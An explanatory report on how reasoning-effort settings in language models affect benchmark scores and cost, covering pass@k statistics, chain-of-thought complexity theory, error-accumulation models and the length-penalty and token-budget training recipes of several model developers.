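# Reasoning effort at inference time: what it does to benchmark scores, what it costs, and whether adaptive or self-checking reasoning helps

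## Reasoning models, effort settings and the benchmarks used to test them

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. The text of those steps is called the reasoning trace, and it is made up of word pieces called reasoning tokens. Users can ask most reasoning models to reason more or less through an effort setting, which is either a number or a label such as low, high or max. Test-time compute is all the computation used to produce an answer after training, and raising the effort setting is one way to use more of it.

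Companies often hide the reasoning trace but still charge for it. OpenAI tells developers to expect anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. It bills these tokens as output, although its API never returns them. A user who raises the effort setting therefore pays for more hidden text in the hope of a better answer. Most of the evidence on how often answers improve comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or automatic tests.

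An algebra problem shows what extra steps can do. It comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek explained how it trained its first widely used reasoning model. For a > 1, find the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x.

Squaring twice gives x⁴ − 2ax² − x + a² − a = 0. Squaring can add roots that do not satisfy the original equation. In general only one of the four roots satisfies it, so the correct answer is that root, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. With a = 3, the quartic has the roots 1, −2, about 2.30 and about −1.30, and only x = 1 satisfies the original equation. Adding all four roots gives the wrong answer, 0, because the roots of a quartic with no x³ term add up to zero.

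Suppose a model gets this problem at two effort settings. At low effort, it squares twice, concludes from the missing x³ term that the answer is 0, and stops. At high effort, it writes the same lines, but then checks the roots in the original equation, discards three of them and answers correctly. These runs are hypothetical, and a real low-effort run might well succeed. But the trace that DeepSeek printed does show a similar step, where the model reaches the quartic, writes "Wait" and starts again from the original equation.

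### How training on checkable answers produces a reasoning model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes the version behind most current reasoning models, in which the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This method needs tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics, where software can compare two expressions, and programming, where a computer can run the code against tests.

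DeepSeek did this in its purest form with R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. For each question the model wrote 16 outputs. Each earned a reward for a correct answer and another for putting the trace between two markers. The training procedure then compared every output with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are correct, leaving aside the formatting reward. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the correct outputs more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 outputs are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

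The reward does not depend on the trace's content or length. On the algebra problem, a run that answers 0 earns nothing, even if its steps are tidy. A run that substitutes the roots back earns the full reward, so such checks become more common in later outputs. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces also grew steadily longer and included more re-checking and more changes of approach.

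This record alone cannot show that length caused the gain, since training changed the whole model at the same time. However, when the researchers doubled the maximum output from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both accuracy and output length jumped, which suggests that the old limit had been holding the model back. The finished R1 went through further training on written examples, partly because R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

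### The o1 chart

OpenAI had introduced its own reasoning model, o1, four months earlier, on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), included two scatter plots of o1's accuracy on AIME, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against test-time compute. Accuracy rose with compute in both. The compute axes were logarithmic, so a straight line would mean that each doubling of compute adds about the same number of percentage points, and that steady gains in accuracy require exponentially more compute.

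OpenAI did not explain how it varied test-time compute. Readers still took the plot to show a general pattern. *o1 a technical primer*, on the Alignment Forum, for example, presented these "test-time scaling laws" alongside the older laws relating a model's training compute to its quality. Early results suggested that the gains depended on the task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reported only modest scores on ARC-AGI, the organisation's own set of puzzles, and OpenAI's human raters did not prefer o1-preview, the early release, on some natural-language tasks. Charts of this kind became common nonetheless. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a technical report from September 2026, plots accuracy and output length against the effort setting.

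### Four controls that people confuse

A user can change how much computation goes into an answer by switching reasoning on or off, changing the effort setting, imposing a token budget, or sampling several answers.

With reasoning off, the model starts on its visible answer at once. Raschka explains that in Qwen3, an open-weight model family, the software forces this by placing an empty reasoning trace at the start of the response. Many companies put "none" at the bottom of the effort scale, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) likewise compares "Non-Think", "High" and "Max" as modes of a single model. Yet turning reasoning on can affect scores far more than raising the effort level afterwards. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6-terra on the 2026 AIME problems and measured 7.3% with reasoning off, 89.7% at low and 97.0% at xhigh, the highest level they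 tried. Claude Sonnet 5's score instead fell from 79.7% with reasoning off to 72.3% at low, perhaps because a model without a hidden trace can still write its working into the visible answer. A claim that "reasoning helps" may therefore rest only on a comparison between reasoning on and off, which doesn't show whether a user should move from medium to high.

Some reasoning models do not let users turn reasoning off. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* documentation, GPT-5.1 was the first OpenAI reasoning model to accept the setting "none", which turns it off. GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept that setting. The open-weight models Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 also always reason, according to the hosting company Tinfoil.

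An effort setting keeps reasoning on and changes how much the model tends to write. Anthropic's *Effort* guide calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort the model still reasons about a hard problem, but less than it would at high effort. On Anthropic's models the setting also affects visible text and tool use. Models follow this signal because developers train them to, and the same instruction would not have the same effect on a model without that training.

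Effort levels have no common unit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes a number from 1 to 100, and its public levels low, high and max stand for 50, 75 and 100. Anthropic recalibrated the levels between Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, so "high" does not produce the same amount of reasoning on both. Some levels duplicate others. According to *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, Kimi K3 treats medium as high, and Gemini 3.8 Flash treats extra-high as high. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of how well models pick the right dictionary meaning of a word, accepts comparisons between models only at the same level. This rules out comparing one company's top level with another's middle one, but two companies' "high" may still stand for very different amounts of computation, a problem that comparing one model with itself avoids.

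A token budget is a hard limit. When a Qwen3 trace reaches it, the software stops the trace and inserts an instruction to finish, and the model answers from whatever it has written. On the algebra problem, stopping a high-effort run just after the quartic would leave it with the same working as the low-effort run, and quite possibly the same wrong answer. OpenAI's cap on output tokens counts reasoning and visible text together. A response that reaches the cap just ends, sometimes before any visible text appears, and the developer is still charged for the reasoning. OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start experimenting.

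Anthropic has been replacing fixed reasoning budgets with effort settings. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* page lists the budgets as deprecated on Claude Opus 4.6 and unsupported on later models such as Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, requests to Claude Fable 5.2 return an error if they set a reasoning budget or try to turn reasoning off. Vercel's gateway, which passes requests on to many companies' models, accepts either an effort level or a reasoning budget in a request, but not both.

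Sampling means asking a model the same question several times and choosing among the answers, for instance by majority vote. It can raise accuracy without changing the effort setting. On the 2024 AIME exams, o1 averaged 74% with one answer per problem and 83% with a vote among 64. When OpenAI drew 1,000 answers and picked one with a learned scoring function, o1 scored 93%. Voting doesn't help when most runs give the same wrong answer, so if three of five runs on the algebra problem answer 0, the vote also returns 0.

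### The benchmarks

Nine benchmarks recur in the evidence on effort.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | A yearly American contest for strong secondary-school mathematicians; 30 problems in 2026 | A whole number |
| MathArena Apex | Very hard problems from recent mathematics contests | A final answer |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Multiple choice, four options |
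| MMLU-Pro | About 12,000 questions across 14 subject areas | Multiple choice, up to ten options |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Questions from specialists in many academic fields | A short answer or multiple choice |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems, with newer ones added over time to limit overlap with training data | Code that must pass tests |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairs and additions to existing software repositories | A code change that must pass tests |
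| DeepSWE | Long software-engineering tasks original to the benchmark | A code change that must pass tests |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line; 89 in version 2.1 | A final state that must pass tests |

The last three consist of agentic tasks, which a model carries out using tools over many calls. A program called a harness passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. The choice of harness affects the score. At maximum effort, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 74.2% of DeepSWE in one harness and 65.5% in another, so a comparison of effort levels must use the same harness throughout.

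The benchmarks differ just as widely in how much room they leave for improvement. In runs by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol scored 99.7% on AIME 2026 at both high and xhigh effort, so these results don't show whether the extra effort helps on harder mathematics. The seven models that DeepSeek compared scored 88.1% to 94.1% on GPQA Diamond but only 36.8% to 56.3% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Scores can also differ between versions of the same benchmark. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 90.6% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 30.0% of version 3.0.

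### Pass@1, pass@k and sampling error

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same model at the same setting can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in one attempt, and evaluators often estimate it by averaging the results of several attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, its chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

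Two models with the same pass@1 can differ widely on pass@k. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, while a second has an even chance on every task. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts per task the first stays at 50% and the second exceeds 99%. A high pass@k only helps someone who can recognise the correct answer, for example by running tests on each attempt. Pass@1 is the relevant score for a user with one attempt and no way to check it.

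The number of tasks also limits how small a difference between two settings a benchmark can detect. If the tasks are a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones, a score p on n tasks with one attempt each has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% accuracy on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 86% to 94%. At the same accuracy, it is 5.5 points on AIME's 30 problems, where a single problem is worth 3.3 points, and about 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro's roughly 12,000 questions. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it is 4.6 points at 75% accuracy.

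Running each problem several times reduces the error from the model's randomness, but not the error from having few problems. Sun and colleagues ran each of the 30 AIME problems ten times. If those 300 attempts were independent, GPT-5.6-terra's 89.7% at low effort would have a 95% interval of about 86% to 93%. The interval they report, which keeps each problem's ten attempts together, is 81% to 96%. They ran their agentic tasks only once per effort level because of cost, whereas DeepSeek ran each DeepSWE task eight times and each Terminal-Bench task three times.

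A difference between two scores is noisier than either score. For two separate samples of 198 questions at around 90%, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points. Running both effort levels on the same questions reduces this error, because questions with the same outcome at both levels cancel out. Suppose higher effort gains ten GPQA questions and loses six that lower effort had solved. The score rises by four questions, or 2.0 points, and the standard error of that paired difference is also about 2.0 points. If each of those 16 questions were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 45% of the time.

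## What theory predicts about longer reasoning

Theoretical work starts from how the network computes and offers explanations for why extra reasoning should help and why the benefit should run out.

### What written steps add to a network of fixed depth

Most language models are transformers. To produce one token, a transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer works on all positions of the input at once. A longer input adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers. A model with 60 layers can therefore do at most 60 rounds of work that build on one another before it has to output a token. Once it reads that token back as input, it has another 60 rounds. Researchers call the steps a model writes out before its answer a chain of thought.

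Theory predicts that written steps help with problems such as tracking five cups, A to E, through a list of swaps. Swapping positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 4 turns ABCDE into BACDE, BCADE, BCEDA and finally DCEBA. A model that writes down each arrangement can work out the next one from the latest arrangement and the next swap. A network that answers at once has to combine all the swaps inside its layers. It could merge them in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, but 1,000 swaps would take ten rounds and a million would take twenty, while the number of layers is fixed. A faster method may exist, but complexity theorists conjecture that no fixed depth is enough for lists of every length. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes that one or two layers suffice when the steps are written out.

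*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a transformer can compute with a given number of written steps.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class for circuits of fixed depth whose gates can take a majority vote | Whether a string has an even number of 1s |
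| About log n | Only problems in L, the class for programs with very little memory | No practical case known where these steps help |
| Proportional to n | At least everything a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise | The final order of the five cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time | Systems of linear equations |

Most of this table follows from two bounds. If a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves a problem in t steps, some transformer can solve it with about t written steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes t steps on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² steps.

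In the construction for the cups, the last token written encodes the current arrangement. The network's attention mechanism, which looks up earlier positions, retrieves the next swap from the input. A later part of the network then finds the result in what is effectively a table of 120 arrangements by 10 possible swaps, and the model writes it as the next token.

The construction uses an idealised transformer. Its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, its attention weights every selected position equally, and it can normalise chosen parts of its internal state. The claim that tracking the cups requires written steps also depends on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a conjecture that is widely believed but unproved. NC¹ covers problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and tracking five objects is among the hardest of them.

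Later, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) fixed the precision at a constant number of bits, which is closer to real hardware. Without written steps, such transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates. With T steps, they can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any number of steps that is at least n, raising that number to a power slightly above 1 makes new problems solvable. Some familiar problems also require a minimum number of steps. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that, for transformers in which each attention lookup selects a single position, multiplication needs a number of steps at least proportional to the input length.

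### Serial tasks should gain, but missing facts should stay missing

These results suggest that extra reasoning should help most on tasks where each step needs the result of the previous one, such as tracing a program's variables. It should add little on tasks where one pass is enough, such as sorting messages by topic.

The theorem doesn't cover factual knowledge. Without tools, a reasoning trace comes only from the prompt, the model's weights and random sampling. If neither the prompt nor the weights contain the date of a battle, a longer trace can only produce a guess. Reasoning may still help the model recall a fact that is in its weights but that it wouldn't produce immediately, or rule out some options in a multiple-choice question. Many benchmark questions need both facts and serial steps, so the prediction for them is less clear.

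He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested the serial part on a problem similar to the cups problem. The task was to combine a list of rotations drawn from a set of 60, where a guess is right 1.7% of the time. They trained small transformers to write every intermediate result, and these models were right every time on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced this trace with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, so the benefit came from the trace's content rather than the extra tokens. Models without a trace could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

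Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and they caution that training may not find them. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the same rotation problem in words. With its full trace, the model solved 62% of problems with 4 rotations and 29% with 8, but at most 7.5% of longer ones, although some transformer could solve all of them by writing one result per rotation.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, studied whether a model trained on short traces will reason correctly in longer ones. In their idealised model of learning, with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of encoding position, they could expect this only for problems in TC⁰, which removes the theoretical advantage of written steps. They recovered that advantage by giving each memory location its own marker and having the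 trace record changes instead of current values. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that rewarding only final answers can teach step-by-step reasoning, but only with the right training data.

The theory above does not determine how benchmark scores change with reasoning length. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) offers a possible link, because it reports that models solve a given question only when the reasoning trace exceeds a certain number of tokens. If every question had such a threshold, a benchmark score would rise as longer traces passed more of the thresholds, and then flatten. Thresholds alone would not explain a score that falls with length.

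### How errors accumulate

If each step of a chain is right with probability p, steps fail independently, and one error makes the final answer wrong, a chain of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. With 100 steps that are each right 99% of the time, the probability of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the model catches and corrects 80% of its errors, the chance of an uncorrected error falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the probability of success rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%.

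Small changes in step accuracy have large effects on the length of task a model can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the number of steps at which the success rate drops to a chosen level s as ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the step accuracy. For s = 50%, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 346 at 99.8%.

By the same arithmetic, doubling the chain to 200 steps without any repair cuts success from 37% to 13%. If the added steps let the model repair half of all its slips, success returns to about 37%. In general, a trace k times as long matches the original success rate when the model repairs a share 1 − 1/k of its slips, provided the added steps are as error-prone as the original ones. With a trace ten times as long, the model would need to repair 90% of its slips.

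Longer traces can also help by splitting a task into easier steps. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, found that accuracy typically rises and then falls as the number of steps grows. The best length was greater for harder tasks and smaller for more capable models. A simplified formula reproduces this pattern. Let D be the task's difficulty relative to the model's ability, and suppose that each of N steps fails with probability D/N because it is hard, and with a further 1% probability by accident. Success is then

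[(1 − D/N) × 0.99]ᴺ.

For D = 1, the success rate is about 25% with 2 steps, 32% with 7 and 22% with 50. For D = 2, the best number of steps is about 14. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also derives a best length that shrinks as models improve, but notes that a set of problems as mixed as AIME has no single best length.

The weak point of these calculations is the assumption that errors are independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked for a running sum, one word per turn. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 turns. The researchers then planted mistakes in the earlier turns. The more they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this affected larger models too. With reasoning on, however,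 Qwen3 models were as accurate after a history full of mistakes as after a clean one.

If a single slip always makes the final answer wrong, further slips cannot lower the success rate. But if models can repair slips, and a first slip makes others more likely, then models have more to repair and the 82% above is too optimistic.

Error rates may also rise with depth even when every earlier step is right. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested models on puzzles that require a sequence of exact moves. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. Their formula adds about 0.1 percentage points to the error rate at each step because, they argue, attention to the current state weakens as the trace grows. They fitted that slope to the same accuracy curve, so the formula's close match to the curve is not independent evidence for it. They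 also compared puzzles that needed different numbers of moves, so their results do not show that longer reasoning on the *same* puzzle does harm.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the basic model is too pessimistic. From earlier studies, they estimate that only about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant context, and they expect most serious errors to occur at those tokens. If only 9 of 100 steps could ruin the answer, a 1% error rate per step would give 91% success instead of 37%. They offer no new measurements, but other tests have found very long correct runs. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in one reply with at least 80% accuracy, which implies about 99.99% accuracy per step if the error rate is constant.

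### Longer reasoning as a wider spread of answers

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, explain the rise and fall without relying on the number of reasoning steps. Whenever a model tried to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. On GSM-8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average reasoning trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at nearly 16,000 tokens.

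In their model, answers lie along a line. The model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ_π and variance σ_π², and the reward is a bell curve with its peak at μ_r and variance σ_r². Writing S for σ_π² + σ_r², the expected reward is

(1/√(2πS)) × exp(−(μ_r − μ_π)²/(2S)).

Suppose the model's typical answer is 3 units from the peak and σ_r² = 1. With σ_π² = 1, nearly all answers miss, and the expected reward is 0.030. Widening the distribution to σ_π² = 8 puts more answers near the peak and raises the expected reward to 0.081. At σ_π² = 49, the answers are so scattered that the expected reward drops to 0.052. The expected reward is highest when S equals the squared distance between the two means. If the typical answer is already close to the peak, any widening lowers the expected reward.

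Ghosal and colleagues therefore call the early gains an illusion, since the typical answer has not improved. As evidence, they sampled several answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when answers are more varied. On GSM-8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. They also split a 16,000-token budget across separate shorter traces and took a majority vote. This raised accuracy by about 10 points over normal reasoning, whereas repeated "Wait" prompts lowered it by about 12.

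The analogy is loose because a whole-number answer close to the right one is still wrong. The experiments covered only models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Forcing a model past its own stopping point also differs from raising an effort setting, since training can teach a model to stop once further tokens would improve the answer too little.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

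These mechanisms could all operate at once, and a curve that rises and then falls fits several of them. Rising entropy doesn't distinguish between them either, because random slips also scatter the answers. A more informative experiment would sample many answers to the same question at several trace lengths and record the most common answer as well as the average score.

Suppose most short runs on the algebra problem from the previous section give the answer 0. If longer reasoning supplies missing serial steps, the most common answer should change to the correct root. If it only makes the answers more varied, a few runs should reach the root, but 0 should remain the most common answer. In that case, sampling tokens more randomly in short runs should have a similar effect, and pass@k could keep rising with longer reasoning after pass@1 has started to fall.

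If accumulated slips cause the failure, they should be visible in the reasoning traces. Correcting the first wrong step and letting the model continue should then restore most of the lost accuracy. The loss should also grow with the number of steps a task requires, which is not a factor in Ghosal and colleagues' model.

Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely increased the number of steps a model could carry out, in contrast to the gains on school arithmetic. Theory gives a reason to expect little from voting on strongly serial tasks when the answers come without traces, because a vote among a fixed number of such answers is still a computation of fixed depth, as He and colleagues proved.

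## How models are trained to follow an effort setting

The best point to stop reasoning differs from one task to the next. Developers teach a model where to stop during post-training, the stage that follows its initial training on large amounts of text, and they can make the stopping point depend on the effort setting. A common way to do this is to penalize the model for each reasoning token, with a smaller penalty at higher settings.

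### A price on reasoning tokens

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* sets out one such scheme with its formulas. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added a line to the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. The line gives an effort number b between 1 and 100 and explains that "higher values request more thorough reasoning". The model wrote several responses to each training question at each of a limited number of effort levels. DeepSeek then subtracted a length penalty from the reward of each response:

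penalty = min{C, k(b) × ℓ/L}

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length and C is the largest deduction that a response can incur. The coefficient k(b) sets the price of a token at effort b:

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min)/τ)

At b_min, the lowest effort level in training, the coefficient is k₀. A larger k₀ shortens the reasoning at every level. The decay constant τ controls how much the levels differ, because the coefficient falls to about 37% (1/e) of its value each time b rises by τ.

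For illustration, let τ be 25, and consider efforts 50, 75 and 100, which users know as low, high and max. The penalty per token at high effort is then 37% of the penalty at low effort, and at max it is 14%. Suppose also that a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and that the penalty for 10,000 reasoning tokens is 0.2 at low effort. The penalty for the same tokens is then 0.074 at high and 0.027 at max. Another 10,000 tokens therefore increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points at low effort, 7.4 at high and 2.7 at max.

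By this measure, if checking the roots in the algebra problem by substituting them back takes 500 tokens, the penalty is only 0.01 at low effort. A model that would otherwise answer 0 therefore gains from the check at every effort level. At low effort, the model should first drop steps that rarely change the answer, such as solving the problem again by another method.

DeepSeek compared each response with others to the same question, as it did for R1-Zero, but only with those at the same effort level. The responses being compared therefore had the same penalty per token, and a short response at low effort was never compared with a long one at max effort.

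The penalty also changes what a model learns from very easy and very hard questions. R1-Zero learned nothing from a question when all 16 of its outputs were correct. With a length penalty, a model still learns from such a question, because the shorter responses get higher rewards. The shorter responses also get higher rewards when all of them are wrong, so questions beyond the model's ability push it towards stopping sooner.

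DeepSeek used the penalty for agentic tasks as well as for single answers. The model uses the same weights at every level, and setting a number between two trained levels produces an intermediate amount of reasoning. The public levels cover only the upper half of the scale.

### Why the price falls exponentially

An appendix to the DeepSeek report justifies the exponential by working out how long a model should reason about a single question. Let p(ℓ) be the probability of solving it after ℓ reasoning tokens. The best length is the one that maximises

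p(ℓ) − k(b) × ℓ/L.

At that length, the last token adds exactly as much expected reward as it costs, so p′(ℓ) = k(b)/L. Economists call the benefit of one more unit its marginal utility, and here the unit is a token. DeepSeek assumes that this benefit also decays exponentially, roughly as a × exp(−ℓ/s), where s is the number of tokens over which it falls to 37%. Taking logarithms of both exponentials gives a straight line:

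best length ≈ constant + (s/τ) × b

Equal steps in effort should therefore add equal numbers of tokens. With τ = 25, moving from low to high adds s tokens, and so does moving from high to max.

Two hypothetical tasks show what follows. Suppose that the model cannot solve either task without reasoning and would always solve it given unlimited tokens, but that the benefit of reasoning fades five times as slowly on the second task. With the prices from the example above, and leaving the cap C aside, the best lengths and the resulting success rates are:

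| Effort | Fast task (s = 4,000): tokens | Fast task: solved | Slow task (s = 20,000): tokens | Slow task: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (low) | 10,100 | 92% | 18,300 | 60% |
| 75 (high) | 14,100 | 97% | 38,300 | 85% |
| 100 (max) | 18,100 | 99% | 58,300 | 95% |

Each step up removes 63% of the remaining failures, so the gains shrink even though each step adds the same number of tokens. The slow task gains far more from a higher setting but also uses five times as many extra tokens. DeepSeek's measured response lengths differ between tasks in a similar way. From effort 25 to effort 100, the average response grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens on AIME 2026 and from 29,100 to 86,100 on MathArena Apex. That is about 90 extra tokens per point of effort on AIME and 760 on the much harder Apex problems.

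The cap can change this result. Suppose the length penalty cannot exceed 0.5. On the slow task at low effort, stopping at 18,300 tokens earns 0.60 − 0.37 = 0.23 on average. Continuing to 60,000 tokens earns 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, because the penalty stops growing after 25,000 tokens. The low setting would then encourage very long reasoning on hard tasks, contrary to its purpose. DeepSeek says lengths beyond the cap need separate treatment.

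It also describes the derivation as a local approximation, and does not claim that real lengths follow a straight line or even rise on every question, because the effort instruction may change the model's strategy directly, sampling is random, and agents take different numbers of turns. Another limitation is that the assumed benefit curve stays above zero at every length, so extra reasoning can be wasteful but can never make an answer worse.

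### Recipes for other models

In July 2026, before DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came out, Raschka compared developers' published recipes for several open-weight models. These models offer different effort settings and receive the user's choice in different ways.

| Model | Developer | Settings | How the request reaches the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | Non-think, High, Max | Max adds an instruction to the system prompt |
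| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Low, high, max | An instruction in the prompt |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | Thinking, instant | Instant mode starts the response with an empty trace |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | Any number from 0 to 1 | A number in the system prompt |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | Off, medium, regular, plus an optional token budget | Medium adds a tag to the user's latest message |
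| Qwen3 | Alibaba | On, off, plus an optional token budget | "Off" starts the response with an empty trace |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Low, medium, high | A label in the system prompt |

Inkling's training recipe is the closest to that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Inkling's system prompt specifies an effort level, such as 0.8, which determines the penalty for each token during reinforcement learning. This reinforcement learning made up most of Inkling's post-training and used more than 30 million sampled runs. Thinking Machines Lab has not published the reward formula or the penalties, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation above for Inkling.

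For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek instead trained separate specialist models for its reasoning modes, each with its own length penalty and context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once). Max had a lighter penalty and a longer window than High. Max also has an added instruction that calls for "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and tells the model to write out even the hypotheses it rejects.

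DeepSeek then combined these specialists, and others for fields such as mathematics and coding, through on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own responses, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the specialists, which act as its teachers. DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had more than 40, so the effect of its length penalty probably reached the released model at least partly through them. *ORBIT* (2026), a research method for adjustable reasoning, also uses reinforcement learning at each effort level, followed by distillation.

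DeepSeek also tested V4's modes with different context windows on knowledge and reasoning tasks: 8,000 tokens for Non-think, 128,000 for High and 384,000 for Max. Some of the difference between their scores may come from the window size, because a reasoning trace too long for High's window can still finish under Max.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 to follow effort levels by estimating a token budget for each training problem. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a correct response within the budget earned a reward of 1, a wrong one earned 0, and any response that exceeded the budget earned −1. The company first trained a max-effort specialist with a generous budget, then lowered the budget for high and low effort. It repeated this for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, and distilled the resulting nine specialists into one model. According to *Kimi K3* in the newsletter arxiviq,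 each specialist served as the teacher for its own combination of domain and effort level.

These budgets create different incentives from a per-token penalty. Suppose a model reaches its budget and would almost certainly find the answer within 500 more tokens. Under Kimi K3's rule, continuing earns −1 even if the answer is right, so a wild guess is the better choice. Under the illustrative DeepSeek penalties, those 500 tokens would reduce the reward by only 0.01 at low effort, so the model should continue. Kimi K3's rule also gives the model no incentive to use fewer tokens once it is within the budget. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, a correct answer after 9,000 earns the same reward as one after 1,000.

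Moonshot AI had already found a drawback of budgets while developing the earlier Kimi K2.5. A model trained under a fixed budget can adapt so closely to short solutions that allowing it more tokens no longer improves its results. The company's remedy, called Toggle, alternates between training phases with a budget and phases without one. The budget for each problem is based on the lengths of the model's own correct responses, and it applies only once the model solves that problem often enough. In a test on another Kimi model, K2 Thinking, Toggle cut output by 25–30% with little change in benchmark scores. The reduction carried over from mathematics and coding to GPQA and MMLU-Pro. However, Toggle does not create effort levels, because both phases update the same weights and the finished model has no switch between them.

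### Training for a hard stop

A token budget at inference time raises a different problem, because it can force the model to answer before it finishes reasoning. To prepare Nemotron 3 Ultra for this, NVIDIA cut off ordinary reasoning traces at random points and attached the original final answers. NVIDIA did not train the model to produce the marker that closes the trace, so the model learned to answer after an interruption but not to interrupt itself. On the algebra problem, an example might stop at the quartic and then give the correct root. Some examples must therefore train the model to give answers that the visible steps do not yet support.

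To create Nemotron's medium setting, NVIDIA first trained the model on examples that gpt-oss-120b had written at its own medium effort. In later reinforcement learning, about 2.5% of the prompts also requested medium effort, and NVIDIA adjusted the reward on those prompts for length. Users can combine either reasoning mode with a token budget.

Qwen3 can also answer from an interrupted trace, though its developers did not train it to do so. The ability emerged when they trained the model to reason or not on request, using a mixture of examples with full traces and examples with empty ones.

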